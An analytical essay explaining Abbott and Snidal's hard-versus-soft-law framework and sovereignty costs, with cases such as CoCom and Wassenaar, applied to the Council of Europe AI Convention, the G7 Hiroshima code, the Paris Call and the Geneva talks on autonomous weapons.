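# Sovereignty costs: Abbott and Snidal on hard and soft law, applied to AI treaties

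## What makes international law hard or soft, and what hard law gives states

International law consists mostly of rules that states make for themselves. There is no world legislature to pass them or world police force to enforce them, so a government that breaks a treaty may face nothing worse than complaints and a damaged reputation. States sign treaties anyway, and some have even let international judges rule on their tariffs or on whom they may dismiss from their armies. They also sign many declarations, guidelines and loosely worded conventions that commit them to very little. Why would a government accept binding rules that nobody can impose on it, and why does it so often prefer something looser? Governments negotiating over artificial intelligence face the same choice between binding rules and looser commitments.

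Kenneth Abbott, a legal scholar, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, gave an influential answer in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. It appeared in the Summer 2000 issue of the international relations journal *International Organization*, which was devoted to legalization, the degree to which an international arrangement has the properties of law. The issue's *Introduction*, by Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, described a real but uneven move to law. Trade disputes had acquired something close to a court, while exchange rates had no precise legal rules and many Asian governments had rejected legalized institutions. Realists, who hold that power decides what states do and that legal limits on them are weak or imaginary, have trouble explaining why governments work so hard to write those limits. Abbott and Snidal treat legal form as a tool that states make harder or softer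 to suit the problem. In their view, softer law is often the better choice on its merits, rather than a failed attempt at harder law.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The whole journal issue uses the definition of legalization from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which Abbott and Snidal wrote with three others. The definition has three dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

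Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those who accept it. If a state breaks a legal obligation, the states it injures can make legal claims and seek legal remedies, which they cannot do over a broken political promise. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is at the high end because its Article 24 makes the archives of a diplomatic mission inviolable at all times and in all places, with no conditions. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, is at the low end because its signatories specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a legal agreement. Most arms control treaties fall in between because they let a party withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests".

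Precision is how unambiguously a rule sets out what it requires, allows or forbids. A speed limit is more precise than a ban on reckless driving. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances contains detailed rules, whereas the labor agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards" and leaves them to work out what that means. Vagueness causes more problems between states than within them. National courts can clarify a phrase like "due care" through years of precedent, but where there is no court, the governments that a vague rule is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves.

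Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. States have delegated a lot of authority to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the governments concerned. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which outlaws nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone other than the parties.

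Hard law means binding obligations that are precise (or that a court or regulator can make precise) and a third party with authority to interpret and implement them. Soft law begins when an arrangement is weaker in any of these three respects, so a treaty can be soft. Olsson, in *Four Competing Approaches to International Soft Law*, points to the United Nations climate convention, a binding treaty in which developing countries' commitments depend on rich countries first providing money and technology. Olsson considers such provisions almost impossible to breach.

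### The notation, and two cases

Abbott and Snidal write the combinations in shorthand. A capital letter means that an arrangement scores high on a dimension, a lower-case letter means moderate, and a dash means low but not necessarily absent, so {O,P,D} is fully hard law. For delegation, a consultative body that helps governments bargain with each other gets a dash. A body that does substantial information-gathering or monitoring, or that offers non-binding arbitration, gets a d. Only strong courts or independent administrative power get a D.

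Abbott and colleagues rate each of the three dimensions as just high or low, which gives eight combinations. They rank these roughly from hardest to softest, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least.

| Notation | Examples |
|---|---|
| {O,P,D} | World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property; European human rights convention |
| {O,-,D} | Early European Community competition rules |
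| {O,P,-} | US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol |
| {-,P,D} | Agenda 21, the 1992 Rio conference's plan for environment and development |
| {O,-,-} | 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer |
| {-,-,D} | World Bank; United Nations specialized agencies |
| {-,P,-} | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| {-,-,-} | Group of 7; spheres of influence |

The two rows that combine a D with low obligation overstate the delegation in their examples. That delegation is moderate and administrative, since states almost never set up a court to apply rules that do not bind them. The codings are rough in general. Abbott and colleagues call the Helsinki Final Act "moderately precise" in their text but list it under high precision, and Abbott and Snidal acknowledge that they have no formal coding criteria.

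World trade law is the standard example of hard law. In 2000 the WTO's agreements were binding and very detailed, and panels and an appellate tribunal decided disputes about them. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, lawyers who wanted judges had argued for decades with pragmatists who wanted room for diplomacy. Goldstein and colleagues count the WTO as a win for the lawyers, because its panels resolve legal questions where earlier ones might have brokered a compromise. But Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, say that trade law comes closest to the ideal of hard law "at least formally". In practice, a WTO panel cannot force a losing government to comply and can only authorize the winner to withdraw trade concessions of equal value. The appellate tribunal also depends on governments to appoint its members, and in December 2019 it lost the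 quorum it needs to hear cases after the United States had blocked new appointments.

Abbott and Snidal code the Soviet bloc's Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, by contrast, as {o,p,-}, meaning that it was moderately binding and moderately precise, with little delegation. The Soviet Union completely dominated the other members and could have ruled them by force alone, but it found force inefficient. From the mid-1950s it used the council to offer them cheap and secure fuel and raw materials in return for accepting its control. Because the legal commitments were weak, Moscow could return to coercion whenever it liked, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. The letters therefore measure how hard the law is, not how much power a state has over the others, which can be great even under a soft arrangement.

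### Hard is not the same as strict

The letters also don't measure how much a rule demands. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave content out of their definition, so a nonbinding conference declaration can have exactly the same substance as a binding treaty. The political scientist George Downs and colleagues, whom Abbott and Snidal cite, complain that much international cooperation consists of agreements to do what the parties would have done anyway. Such an agreement could score {O,P,D} without changing what the parties do.

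A precise rule need not be strict. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour. A "drive slowly" sign might bring them down to 40, if that is what they take "slowly" to mean, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them down.

The definition also leaves out compliance, with good reason. If "hard" already meant "obeyed", nobody could ask whether hard law makes states more obedient. Compliance can also mislead as a measure, because states comply perfectly with a treaty that requires nothing of them. Shaffer and Pollack borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who uses "compliance" to mean only that behavior matches a rule and "effectiveness" to mean that the rule caused the behavior.

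### Four benefits of hard law

Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law, though not necessarily stricter than soft law, helps states in several ways. It makes their promises credible, makes agreements easier to run, opens up new political strategies such as litigation, and fills the gaps that every agreement contains. But a state that commits itself also gives up some freedom of decision, a loss they call sovereignty costs.

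A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would harm whoever made it. Suppose two countries agree to scrap a weapon. Whichever destroys its stock first is exposed until the other follows, so neither will go first unless it expects the other to follow. Hard law makes the consequences of reneging worse in several ways. Precise wording makes it harder to pass off a violation as a difference of interpretation, and a third party can declare publicly that a violation took place. There may also be legal sanctions, such as the withdrawal of trade concessions. Shaffer and Pollack add that when a legislature writes a treaty into national law, people inside the country gain a means of holding the government to it, so a breach harms the government at home as well as abroad.

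Much of this rests on reputation, which states can sometimes protect even while breaking treaties. Abbott and Snidal give the example of the United States, which frequently violated its treaties with Native American tribes in the nineteenth century and tried to present them as different in kind from its treaties with European countries. They infer from this effort that the violations would otherwise have damaged its reputation across all its agreements. That seems fair, but if the distinction worked, it also means a powerful state could break a whole class of treaties with little damage to its reputation.

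Hard law also makes an agreement easier to manage once it is in force. Without agreed procedures, every dispute over what the parties promised becomes a new negotiation in which each side uses all its leverage. The WTO, by contrast, has standing committees, a body that reviews members' trade policies, and dispute panels, so members always have somewhere to take a problem. Legal form also limits the arguments parties can make. Abbott and colleagues note that once a commitment is a legal rule, the parties have to argue about its text, purpose and history, and can no longer legitimately appeal to interest or power alone.

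Law and a court give a government with a grievance the option of filing a case instead of making threats. This option is most useful to governments too weak to make effective threats. In some systems, private individuals can sue too. In 1999, individual applicants won a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights that Britain's ban on homosexuals in the armed forces violated their right to privacy. This is one of the cases with which Goldstein and colleagues open the issue.

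Every treaty has gaps because negotiators cannot foresee everything, which makes it what economists call an incomplete contract. States can delegate the job of filling those gaps to courts, as they did in European competition law. The 1957 Treaty of Rome explicitly bans price fixing, but its drafters could not list every other way firms might restrict competition. They added a general ban on agreements that distort competition and left the courts to apply it. Judges and regulators have since built a detailed body of law on that vague ban, which is why Abbott and colleagues rank binding, delegated but imprecise law ({O,-,D}) nearly level with law that is also precise ({O,P,D}). Some governments prefer to leave courts less discretion. When states met in Rome in 1998 to create an international criminal court, the United States pressed for precise definitions of each crime because vague ones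 would have given judges more power.

Abbott and Snidal expect states to choose hard law when the gains from cooperation are large and cheating would be both very tempting and very harmful. Hard law is less necessary where nobody gains by cheating. For example, countries mostly follow technical standards without outside enforcement, since a country that departs from the common standard chiefly hurts itself. The prediction fits trade well but, going by the table above, fits arms control only in part. Few fields offer more reason to cheat or more harm from cheating, and the US–Soviet treaties were binding and precise, as predicted. But they delegated very little, which the benefits of hard law alone cannot explain.

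### Objections to the three dimensions

Many international lawyers reject the idea that law comes in degrees. Weil made this case in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983), well before Abbott and Snidal. Weil would call a vague treaty rule soft law, but thought that precise texts that bind nobody are "simply not law at all" and that using one label for both fosters confusion. Jan Klabbers argued in articles of the 1990s, summarized by Shaffer and Pollack, that nothing can be "more or less binding". *More soft statehood* (2010), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, illustrates the point with the question of what anyone should do with a passport, or a marriage, from a "soft" state.

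Weil thought that international law exists to let very different states live side by side and cooperate, and that it could not do this if nobody could tell what was law and what was not. Knop (2020), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Prosper Weil*, reports that several later scholars think practice has overtaken his view, but some still worry that lawyers can no longer tell their clients what counts as law.

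Shaffer and Pollack reply that the two camps are looking at different stages. A judge settling a dispute must decide whether the text is binding or not, while a negotiator still drafting it can choose among many degrees of commitment. Abbott and Snidal want to explain what negotiators choose, so they need the continuum.

This answer is good as far as it goes, but it leaves the obligation dimension unclear. Abbott and colleagues give a low obligation score to treaty clauses that only require states to "endeavor" to do something. Weil would say that such a clause is fully binding but requires little, and he seems right. Obligation is closer to all-or-nothing than the other two dimensions are, and some of the clauses in the middle of its scale are binding ones with weak requirements.

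Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope raise the opposite objection in *Alternatives to “Legalization”* (2001). They call the definition too narrow because it covers only the formal features of law and omits the sources of its force. People follow law partly because they see it as legitimate, because it fits what they already do, and because they helped make it. Finnemore and Toope's main example of what the definition omits is customary law, which grows out of what states do and has no founding text.

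*Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), by the editors of the special issue, argues that criticizing other people's concepts is easier than building one, and that the critics offered no alternative that was both as broad as they wanted and coherent. That is true, and it defends the three dimensions as a way of sorting agreements, but it does not answer the harder half of the complaint, which the editors themselves list, that the definition includes no theory of what generates obligation. Abbott and colleagues assume that states accept the international legal system. The benefits of hard law depend on that acceptance, since calling a promise "law" makes breaking it more damaging for a state only if other governments, or voters at home, think that breaking the law is worse than breaking one's word.

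## Sovereignty costs and the other reasons states choose softer law

The US–Soviet arms treaties had no third party to judge compliance, and Abbott and Snidal explain choices like this by the drawbacks of hard law. The drawback they stress most is the sovereignty cost, which is the freedom of decision, authority or independence a state loses by accepting a legal commitment.

### What a state gives up

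Sovereignty costs are smallest when a state must accept a result it dislikes on a single issue, such as cutting a tariff it would rather keep. They are larger when it gives up authority over a whole field of decisions. A government that has accepted international rules on subsidies, for example, can no longer run its industrial policy as it likes, even in cases nobody foresaw when it signed. They are largest when outsiders reshape the relation between a state and its own citizens, as the European Court of Human Rights did when it ruled on whom Britain could dismiss from its armed forces.

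Scholars dispute what sovereignty means. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes four meanings: control within the state, control over what crosses its borders, recognition by other states, and the exclusion of outsiders from domestic authority. A state can have some of these without the others. Abbott and Snidal set the dispute aside and rely on the fact that governments often perceive international law as an infringement on their sovereignty. That is reasonable in a theory of what governments choose, since they act on what they perceive. But it also makes the theory hard to disprove, because whenever a government picks soft law, one can say that it must have perceived a high cost. The theory explains these choices only if one can tell in advance where the costs will be high.

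Abbott and Snidal offer some ways to judge how high sovereignty costs will be. One is to look at how legalized the arrangement is, because obligation, precision and delegation each add to the cost. Under a legal obligation, a state that changes its mind and stops complying breaks the law. Precision removes a state's room to read a rule in its own favor, although it can also protect the state by leaving a court less to decide. Delegation has the highest sovereignty cost, because nobody can foresee what an independent body will decide. In 1964, for example, the European Court of Justice ruled that Community law overrides conflicting national law, a principle the governments had not written into the Treaty of Rome.

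Governments often refuse to take this kind of risk. The Genocide Convention sends disputes between its parties to the International Court of Justice, but Hathaway notes in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008) that many states opted out of that clause when they ratified the convention. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012) quotes Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle, who find that significant delegations are rare.

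Sovereignty costs also vary by subject. In national security, a bad ruling by outsiders could leave a country exposed to an enemy, so governments that accept exact limits on their missiles still want to judge violations for themselves. In technical fields such as transport, governments mostly want the same thing and few voters care, so a state loses little by accepting a rule. But hard law also brings few benefits there, so technical rules won't necessarily be hard law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give the example of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which 27 members harmonize their inspections of ships without a binding treaty.

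Some governments that expect to lose power welcome the loss of sovereignty, because the treaty will constrain their successors. Hathaway cites research by the political scientist James Vreeland on agreements with the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments on condition that they change their policies. A government is more likely to seek such an agreement when more domestic actors can block legislation, and the agreement then helps it force the changes through. Abbott and Snidal likewise expect governments that are unsure of their hold on power to accept harder law than secure ones would.

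### Consent and the right to leave

Hathaway thinks that scholars exaggerate sovereignty costs, partly because they define them too broadly. If an unwelcome result on one issue counts, then every international law that changes what a state does has a sovereignty cost, and so does any other event that changes an outcome. She prefers to count only reductions in a state's autonomy. By that measure, an agreement that delegates no authority has little or no sovereignty cost. She has a point about the low end of the range of sovereignty costs, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary compromises of cooperation.

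Her main argument is that states consent to delegation and can nearly always take the authority back. WTO members, for example, may withdraw, so in her view they have not meaningfully lost sovereignty. She concludes that delegation is often better understood as a use of sovereign authority than as a reduction of it.

This is a good answer to people who call international courts illegitimate, but a weaker answer to Abbott and Snidal. A state that freely accepts a constraint is still bound by it. The right to leave does limit the sovereignty cost, but a state that leaves the WTO also loses its trading rights under WTO rules, and hard law makes promises credible only because a state suffers for abandoning them. Where a state can leave without losing much, Hathaway is right that it gives up little, but other states then have little reason to rely on its promise.

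Hathaway herself lists cases in which consent does not resolve concerns about sovereignty. Those who consent may not be those who normally make the law. In the United States, the Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote without the House of Representatives, and presidents can make some agreements without Congress. A state's preferences may change after it signs. The international body may exceed the powers the parties granted it. A stronger state may also have pressed a weaker one into agreeing.

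Guzman and Meyer describe another way that international law can develop without every state's consent. An international court's judgment usually binds only the parties to the case, but it changes what every other state thinks the law requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that a country may use force to defend an ally only if the ally has suffered an armed attack. Lawyers now treat that ruling as part of the law of self-defense everywhere. Guzman and Meyer call such rulings international common law, and they argue that some states set up courts partly to get more demanding rules than other states would have accepted in a negotiation. If so, a state that agrees to a vague treaty may end up with obligations it would have rejected if the treaty had stated them.

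### Contracting costs, uncertainty and compromise

Besides protecting their sovereignty, states choose softer law because hard law has higher contracting costs, meaning the time, effort and concessions needed to negotiate and ratify an agreement. Negotiators argue longer over words that will bind their governments, and legislatures may then refuse to approve the result. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons in 1979 but gave up on Senate approval after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Reagan administration also declined to seek ratification, but announced that it would keep to the terms as long as Moscow did. Both sides kept to the treaty's precise terms for several years, although it never became legally binding.

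Guzman and Meyer doubt that ratification does much to explain why states outside the United States choose softer law. Authoritarian governments rarely face a legislature that can stop them, and in parliamentary systems the government usually controls the votes. Even an American president can often choose an agreement that needs only a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or no vote. Their objection applies less well to negotiation, which can take years under any constitution.

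Uncertainty is a different problem, because governments may not understand a new issue well enough to predict how a rule will affect them. Abbott and Snidal follow the economists Frank Knight and Daniel Ellsberg in distinguishing gambles with known odds from gambles with unknown odds. If the odds are known, cautious states can write a precise treaty that sets terms for each contingency or a date for renegotiation. If the odds are unknown, many people judge a choice by the worst odds they consider possible, which is called ambiguity aversion.

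A hypothetical example shows how ambiguity aversion can stop a government from signing a treaty. Suppose a binding treaty will bring a country a gain of 10 if a technology develops one way and a loss of 5 if it develops the other way. The government thinks the chance of the good outcome is either one half or one quarter, but has no idea which. The treaty is worth 2.5 on average if the chance is one half, and −1.25 if it is one quarter. A government that gave both possibilities equal weight would value the treaty at about 0.6 and sign. An ambiguity-averse government considers only the worse odds and refuses. Now suppose a softer version offers a gain of only 6 but limits the loss to 1, because the country can back out. This version is worth 0.75 even at the worse odds, so the ambiguity-averse government signs.

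In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman (2003) finds this kind of argument largely unconvincing. If a state can easily back out, its partners can too, which reduces the value of everyone's promises. States that fear surprises could instead write a binding treaty with an escape clause for the events that worry them. Guzman and Meyer add that a state has thousands of legal commitments, so its good and bad bets should roughly even out, as they do for an investor with many stocks. The point about partners is serious, but escape clauses work only for dangers that negotiators can name, and the comparison with an investor fails for a commitment on which a country's survival might depend.

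Soft law can also be a compromise between strong and weak states. Weak states tend to want hard law because it protects them from pressure they could not otherwise resist. Strong states can get much of what they want by bargaining, so they have more to lose from a court that treats everyone alike. A softer arrangement lets strong states keep much of their influence while giving weak states some rules to appeal to. Abbott and Snidal cite Paul Doremus's study of American intellectual property policy. The United States worked through legalized patent arrangements for biotechnology, where bargaining power was fairly equal, but preferred to bargain with countries one at a time over semiconductors, where its bargaining power was greatest.

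### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Export controls illustrate several of these reasons at once. In 1949 the United States and its allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, it had 17 members when it closed in March 1994: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but it worked by consensus, so any member could block another's export of a controlled item, and the United States usually did the blocking.

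Its members accepted that veto while they had a common enemy. After the Cold War, the allies faced a smaller threat, and the veto cost them more in lost sales. The United States and Europe increasingly disagreed about selling to commercially important countries in Asia and the Middle East. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint* concludes from the negotiations of the early 1990s that mutual restraint is impossible when foreign policies diverge.

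CoCom's replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also had to include countries that CoCom had targeted. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, according to the Arrangement's own history. Keeping CoCom's rule would have given Moscow a veto over American exports. The Arrangement adopted its founding document in July 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997) lists 33 members, nearly twice as many as CoCom had. Members coordinate their controls on arms and on "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses, but each government has "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to allow an export.

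Abbott and Snidal present the change as a compromise in which the United States gave up strict enforcement and got a much larger group to agree on which goods to control. A column in The Washington Times (2000), which quotes the rule on sole responsibility, attacked the Clinton administration for sacrificing American sovereignty along with the old veto. The other members could have argued that they had gained sovereignty, since the end of the veto returned their export decisions to them. A softer rule may therefore restore one state's freedom while reducing another's influence, and politicians may describe either change as a matter of sovereignty.

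The case fits the account of compromise well but the three dimensions less well. CoCom was never hard law, because it had no treaty and no court. The main change in 1996 was the loss of the veto, and a veto held by other members is not delegation to a third party. The change fits the dimension of obligation most closely, because a CoCom member was supposed to hold back an export if another member objected, while a Wassenaar member may go ahead.

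### Sanctions that make both sides poorer

Guzman and Meyer explain soft law without relying on sovereignty. They define it more narrowly than Abbott and Snidal do, as nonbinding rules that still shape what states expect of each other, so they count a vague treaty as hard law. They ask why two states that both want an agreement to work would make it easier to break.

Guzman and Meyer's loss avoidance theory explains the choice of softer law by the way states punish each other. When one company breaks a contract with another, a court makes it pay damages, so the other company gains what it loses. States almost never pay damages. A state that breaks a treaty may lose some of its reputation, which makes its future promises less valuable but gives its partner nothing. The partner may also retaliate, for example by raising tariffs, which usually hurts both of them. Punishment therefore leaves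 the parties worse off as a group. Harder law deters more violations, but it increases the joint loss from each violation that still happens.

Suppose, as an illustration, that under a soft rule the chance of a violation is 30% and the resulting sanctions cause the parties a net loss of 1. Under a hard rule, the chance falls to 20% but the net loss rises to 5. The expected loss from sanctions then rises from 0.3 (30% of 1) to 1.0 (20% of 5). The hard rule is worth this extra 0.7 only if a violation causes more than 7 of joint harm, because it makes a violation 10 percentage points less likely and 10% of 7 is 0.7. Joint harm is what the victim loses minus what the violator gains, before any sanctions.

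| Joint harm of a violation | Expected total loss, soft rule | Expected total loss, hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Guzman and Meyer sort the possible outcomes into three groups, and these numbers include all three. In 70% of cases the state complies under either rule, so the choice makes no difference. In 10% it complies only if the rule is hard, so a hard rule is better. In the other 20% it breaks even a hard rule, and the parties would have been better off with a soft one.

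The result depends heavily on how well the hard rule deters violations. If it cut the chance of a violation to 10% instead of 20%, the expected loss from sanctions would be 0.5, only 0.2 more than under the soft rule, and it would prevent twice as many violations. The hard rule would then be the better choice whenever a violation caused joint harm greater than 1.

Guzman and Meyer also suggest that soft law makes outdated rules easier to change. Formal amendment usually needs everyone's agreement, so one government can block it. If breaking a rule carries little penalty, a leading state can openly depart from it and see whether others follow. Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 countries whose nonbinding guidelines restrict nuclear exports. The group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States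 negotiated a nuclear deal with India in 2005 and 2006, Congress changed American law to allow it, and in September 2008 the group agreed to allow the trade. Guzman and Meyer expect states to choose soft law for this purpose when they are unsure that current rules will suit future conditions and when one state, or a few like-minded ones, can lead the change. Abbott and Snidal could explain the same episode as a strong state keeping its freedom of action.

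### Where the explanations differ

Loss avoidance and sovereignty costs often lead to the same prediction. The members of Wassenaar had different foreign policies, so a strict rule would have limited their freedom, and they would probably have broken it fairly often. Either reason is enough to predict a soft arrangement, so the case is not evidence for one over the other.

Fear of sanctions and concern for sovereignty predict different choices for a state that fully expects to obey a treaty. If it worries only about sanctions, it has little to fear from hard law, because sanctions matter only when someone breaks the rules. If it worries about sovereignty, it may still refuse a court, since it can't know how the court will interpret the rules. The reservations to the Genocide Convention fit the sovereignty explanation better, because most of the governments that rejected the International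 Court of Justice's jurisdiction presumably did not expect to commit genocide.

Money damages offer another test of the loss avoidance theory. If violators paid their victims, sanctions would no longer destroy value, and the theory's case for soft law would mostly disappear. States that mainly wanted to avoid this loss should therefore write damages into their treaties. Guzman says they almost never do, and he leaves the reason as an open puzzle. Sovereignty costs may be one reason, since an independent body would have to decide who pays and how much.

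The US–Soviet arms treaties are harder to interpret. Cheating could have done enormous harm, so on the numbers above the parties should have wanted the hardest law available, including a court. Sovereignty costs explain why they didn't create one. But loss avoidance can explain it too, if a superpower that had decided to cheat would have ignored a court anyway. The court would then only have added to the loss from a violation, however harmful the violation was.

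## How hard the existing international AI agreements are

No international agreement on AI is as hard as world trade law, or even as the US–Soviet arms treaties, which were at least binding and precise. Three of the main AI agreements are the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), the code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted through their Hiroshima process (2023), and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026). The table shows this report's own coding of each agreement in Abbott and Snidal's notation, with a few supporting words from the text.

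| Agreement | Code | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Convention | {O,-,-} | "Each Party shall" | "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" | "any other peaceful means of their choice" (for settling disputes) |
| Hiroshima code, with OECD reporting | {-,-,-} | "voluntary guidance" | "appropriate measures" | None; developers report on themselves |
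| Paris Call | {-,-,-} | "This declaration reflects our commitment" | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

### A binding treaty with general duties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened the Convention for signature on September 5, 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind on AI. It has the form of a treaty. States must ratify it and cannot attach reservations, except for one available to federal states.

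The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet binding on anyone. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only the European Union had ratified it, on May 15. The Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from states that are. A waiting period of over three months then applies, so even ratifications completed in December 2026 would not bring the Convention into force before April 2027.

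The duties in the Council of Europe's (2024) treaty are mostly general. Parties must take measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems. They must assess the need for a moratorium or ban only on uses that they themselves consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about legal certainty and enforceability.

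Her criticism is fair for most of the articles, though a few are more specific. For example, people whose human rights an AI system may significantly affect must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. The Convention also requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations, some of which are precise and backed by a court. The Convention doesn't create a court of its own, but someone harmed by a European government's use of AI could still go to the European Court of Human Rights under the older human rights convention.

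The Convention adds a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, which can recommend how to interpret the Convention and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the Convention to public bodies and private companies. A dash for delegation seems right, because the governments are reporting to each other and the Convention gives nobody the power to investigate them. It does require independent oversight of compliance, but each state sets up its own overseer. One could argue that the reports deserve a lower-case d, which Abbott and Snidal give for substantial monitoring. With a dash, the Convention has the same code as the 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer. Both are framework conventions, binding treaties that set general duties and leave the details to later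 agreements.

The Council of Europe also produced the European human rights convention, a standard example of {O,P,D}, so it had a much harder model available. The AI convention is probably softer partly because the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, none of which has ever accepted the European court's jurisdiction, took part in the negotiations. A text with a similar court would probably have lost their support, much as CoCom's veto could not have survived Russian membership.

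### Private companies under the Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence gives governments more freedom in how they regulate private companies than in how they regulate their own agencies. A party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the Convention's main principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can amend the declaration at any time.

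Three parties or signatories had made such declarations by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Norway chose to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, adopted in 2024, before it signed the Convention. Companies selling AI in the EU face detailed rules that regulators and courts enforce, but the rules come from EU law. In a country that chose "other appropriate measures", the same article might lead to much weaker rules.

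The EU also gave up little freedom by ratifying, since it had already decided to regulate these companies. Downs and colleagues similarly complain that states often agree to do what they would have done anyway. The Convention might still make the AI Act harder to repeal, but not by much, because a party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

### Softer texts that cover more

The Hiroshima code is for organizations that develop advanced AI, rather than for states. It lists actions such as identifying and reducing risks before and after a model's release. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme that publishes developers' answers to a common questionnaire about what they do. This makes companies easier to compare, but no outside body rules on whether a company has followed the code.

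Heads of government and company executives signed the Paris Call together on November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They "commit" to many things, but the declaration has no ratification procedure and creates no legal remedies. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate" and consistent with existing practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports the French group CeSIA's criticism that the declaration lacks teeth.

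Although the Paris Call is nonbinding, it goes further than the binding Convention in covering AI models before their release. The Convention mostly excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. In Paris, developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models "including during training and internal use", and they acknowledged risks from loss of control.

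The Paris Call was also easy to change. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on November 9, lists six states and ten companies and remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas that need urgent results. An amendment to the Convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The Call's ease of change is what Abbott and Snidal mean by low contracting costs, although governments may also have accepted the new word quickly because it required nothing definite of them.

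### Security stays out of the binding text

Since sovereignty costs are highest in matters of security, Abbott and Snidal would expect governments to leave security out of AI agreements or make only soft commitments on it. The Convention fits this well. It excludes national defense entirely, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their "national security interests", although those activities must still respect international law. SecurityWeek points out that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as a matter of national security.

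The Council of the EU (2025), which represents EU governments, wrote in a document on the EU's position in the Conference of the Parties that the European Commission should refrain from "discussing or taking any position on" AI activities related to national security. The Conference cannot order a state to do anything, so objecting even to discussion there shows how closely these governments guard their authority.

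The nonbinding Paris Call does cover security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its signatories could include these subjects without giving up much sovereignty because the text is so soft. The binding agreement excludes security, so the two agreements fit the expected pattern.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a more difficult test. Governments hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. On November 21, 2026, a conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts the years 2027 and 2028 to draft an international text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments put off deciding whether the text will be binding. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico,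 led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference decided by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

In Geneva, governments disagreed about whether to have binding rules at all and left the question undecided. That fits the prediction that security rules stay soft, but it differs from the US–Soviet arms treaties, in which the superpowers accepted binding rules and refused only to let outsiders judge their compliance. The cost of delegation cannot explain the Geneva dispute, because a binding protocol could let each party judge its own conduct. Uncertainty about a new technology might explain it, and so might a government's unwillingness to limit a military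 advantage.

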